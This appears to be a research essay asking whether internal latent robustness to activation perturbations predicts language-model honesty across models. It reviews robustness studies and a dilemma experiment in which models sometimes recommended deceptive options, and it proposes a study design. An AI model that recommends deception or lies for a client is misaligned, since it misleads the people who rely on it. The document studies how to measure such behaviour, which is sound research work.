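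*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) disputed the idea that robustness to artificial distortions doesn't transfer to natural changes in images. The team collected 30,000 paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Training on artificially distorted images cut one classifier's error rate on these renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs barely changed. One of the two kinds of distortion was made by disturbing the internal activations of a separate network that redraws images. Classifiers that were more robust to artificial blur were also more robust to real blurry photographs. But error rates roughly doubled when classifiers trained on North American shopfronts had to recognise French ones, and none of the training methods helped much. Transfer seems to depend on whether the artificial change resembles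 the natural one.

The choice of artificial changes matters too. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs and colour changes. Across 21 classifiers, the average correlation between robustness to one corruption and robustness to another was 0.67 if both came from the same category and 0.10 if they didn't. Tests that drew on all six categories better predicted robustness to natural changes. The average correlation was 0.75 for tests with eighteen corruptions from all six categories, compared with 0.67 for tests with six corruptions from two.

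These correlations are much higher than those Taori and colleagues found, partly because Laugros and colleagues measured the plain drop in accuracy instead of effective robustness. They report checking that the classifiers had comparable standard accuracy, but the set ranged from a small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101, so differences in general ability may still have contributed to the correlations. Language models would present the same problem, since a more capable model might do better on both an internal test and an honesty test without one result explaining the other.

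### The nearest evidence on truthfulness

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that correlates latent robustness with honesty across a range of models. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closest in *Think Before You Lie*. They gave models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up, such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a colleague's analysis. Each model recommended either the honest or the deceptive option. The researchers then paraphrased the dilemma, sampled new answers, or added noise to the activations at one layer while the model was writing. The noise vector was only 2% as long as the last token's embedding.

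Deceptive recommendations flipped more often than honest ones under all three disturbances. As a group, then, the answers that flipped more often under internal perturbation also flipped more often when the wording changed. Yuan and colleagues suggest that deception occupies smaller and less stable regions of the model's activation space than honesty does.

A simpler explanation is that the models usually favoured honesty. They preferred the honest option in about 80% of cases when they had to answer at once. If the strength of that preference is normally distributed across dilemmas, with 80% of dilemmas on the honest side, the honest answers would on average be about twice as far as the deceptive ones from the point where the model would switch. Any kind of perturbation would then flip the deceptive answers more often. Gemma 3 27B did assign more than 90% probability to its choices, honest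 or deceptive, but only after writing out its reasoning, which the perturbations could also change.

The experiment measured advice, and a model that tells someone to accept undeserved praise hasn't said anything false, so the results may not apply to lies about facts. The experiment also compared groups of answers, so it doesn't show that the models with the most stable honest answers under noise are the most honest under new kinds of pressure.

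Other studies give reasons to doubt that a single robustness score could describe a model. In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) reworded factual questions and measured how much each model's activations, responses and confidence changed. Among the eight open models, Qwen3.5 9B gave the most consistent responses but had the largest changes in the probability it assigned to them. Llama 3.1 8B's activations changed 3.7 times as much on one dataset as on another, and the ranking of models could also change with the dataset. These figures are rough because Omar and colleagues used only 16 prompts per dataset, and they don't directly measure honesty because responses were compared with each other rather than with the truth. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) likewise reports that the ranking of disturbances by severity depends on the measure used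 and is only partly consistent across models.

### Predicting answers and predicting models

Most of the positive evidence concerns which of a single model's answers are reliable. In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) used an adversarial push to predict whether an answer is correct. For each token of the answer, they pushed the final hidden state in the direction that made the token less likely, in five steps up to a length of 20. They then trained a small classifier on how the probabilities changed and how long a push it took to replace the token.

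In four models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, the method's AUROC was about 6 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. Its calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and how often it is right, was about 55% lower. The classifier also used the unperturbed probabilities, so the perturbation may not account for the whole gain. Because the perturbation is applied after the last layer, the method tests the model's confidence, which can be high even when the model is lying.

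*Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) describes adding noise to a model's activations at the point where it finishes reasoning and starts its answer. Noise added earlier can completely change the reasoning, while noise added later has little effect because the first words of the answer already constrain the rest. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) doesn't perturb activations, but its score includes the sampling temperature at which a correct answer breaks down. It reports that this kind of stability can't be inferred from accuracy alone.

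An evaluator can't use these results to decide which of two models to trust. A single model may well be more likely to keep stating a fact under pressure if it prefers that fact by a wide margin. Xu and colleagues found a modest pattern of this kind using related questions instead of internal perturbations. But a more capable model might have wide margins on nearly every fact and still be more willing to lie for a client. Models with wider margins could therefore be less honest overall, even if each model is more honest about the facts on which its own margins are widest.

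The two questions also need different data. A researcher who tests ten thousand questions on one model can learn a lot about which of its answers will survive, but still has only one data point about models. A correlation across fifty models would help someone choose between them, but it wouldn't show which of the chosen model's answers to doubt.

An experiment on a single model would be an easy place to start. The researcher would find the smallest perturbation that makes the model contradict each known fact in a neutral setting, then put the same facts into pressure prompts and check whether the model more often stays correct on those that needed larger perturbations. The baseline should be the unperturbed logit gap, which outperformed the gradient-based formula in Hu and colleagues' study. Searching for the smallest perturbation would be worth the extra computation only if it improved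 on predictions made from the gap alone.

### A study that would answer the question

To find out whether internal robustness predicts honesty across models, researchers would need the following:

- **Independently trained models.** The models should come from many developers and separate pretraining runs. Fifty fine-tuned versions of Llama would mostly show how fine-tuning changes Llama.
- **A latent-robustness score.** This could be the smallest rotation of the activations that makes a model contradict its own neutral answers on a set share of questions, while its text stays fluent and its neutral answers stay the same. The score should combine several kinds of push, since the image studies found that a varied set predicts better, and should subtract the effect of random directions. The researchers should fix the recipe before they see any honesty results.
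- **Honesty under several shifts.** The models should face new roles, new incentives, unfamiliar wording and long irrelevant contexts, with separate counts of lies, evasions and lost facts.
- **Measures of capability and clean honesty.** These allow the researchers to check whether latent robustness adds anything to what they could learn from ordinary tests.

Clean honesty needs some care. MASK's neutral questions can't supply it, because they only establish what the model believes. The researchers would instead need a reference kind of pressure, such as requests for press statements, and would then measure honesty under other kinds. Following Taori and colleagues, they could define a model's effective honesty as

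E(f) = H_shift(f) − β(H_clean(f), C(f)),

where H is the share of answers that are not lies, C is capability, and β is the honesty one would expect under the shift from a model with that clean honesty and capability. The question is whether latent robustness correlates with E.

Each shift needs its own β. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that, among 23 models, larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU when the researchers replaced words in the questions (r = 0.84), but they lost less on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension (r = −0.47). A single correction for size or capability would be wrong for at least one of these tests.

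Controls can change the conclusion completely. If x is latent robustness, y is honesty under a shift and z is clean honesty, the correlation between x and y with z held constant is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose latent robustness has a correlation of 0.6 with honesty under the shift, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with clean honesty. With clean honesty held constant, the correlation between latent robustness and honesty under the shift falls to 0.22. Most of what the internal test predicted could therefore have been predicted from clean honesty, without any perturbation.

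### How many models it would take

To test whether a correlation r among n models could be due to chance, researchers compute

t = r·√((n − 2)/(1 − r²))

and compare it with the t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Each variable they hold constant costs one more degree of freedom. The table gives the smallest correlation that reaches the usual 5% level, and the approximate chance that a study without controls would detect a true correlation of 0.4.

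| Independent models | Smallest significant correlation | With two variables held constant | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 18% |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 60% |
| 47 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 80% |
| 65 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 92% |

A study of nine models would miss a true correlation of 0.4 about four times in five. When it did detect the correlation, the estimate would be too high, because only estimates above 0.67 would be statistically significant. Thirty models is a reasonable minimum, and close to fifty would be better.

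Noisy scores further raise the number of models needed. If each test's scores correlated at 0.7 with scores from a repeat of the same test, a true correlation of 0.57 between the two tests would appear as about 0.40. Longer tests reduce this problem and usually require fewer resources than finding more models. Researchers who don't work for a model's developer can perturb its internal state only if its weights are public. Omar and colleagues could reach GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only through the companies' interfaces, so they reported no activation results for those models. A correlation among open models might not hold for the leading closed ones.

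Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that making a model more robust internally makes it more honest. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to some corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted performance on new photographs better than robustness to others did, yet training classifiers on images with altered brightness gave them little effective robustness to new photographs. Latent adversarial training has improved resistance to some attacks absent from training, and comparing it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples would test whether raising latent robustness also makes models more honest. If latent robustness rose but the rate of lying didn't change, the internal score might still help evaluators choose between models, but developers couldn't make a model more honest by training for it.
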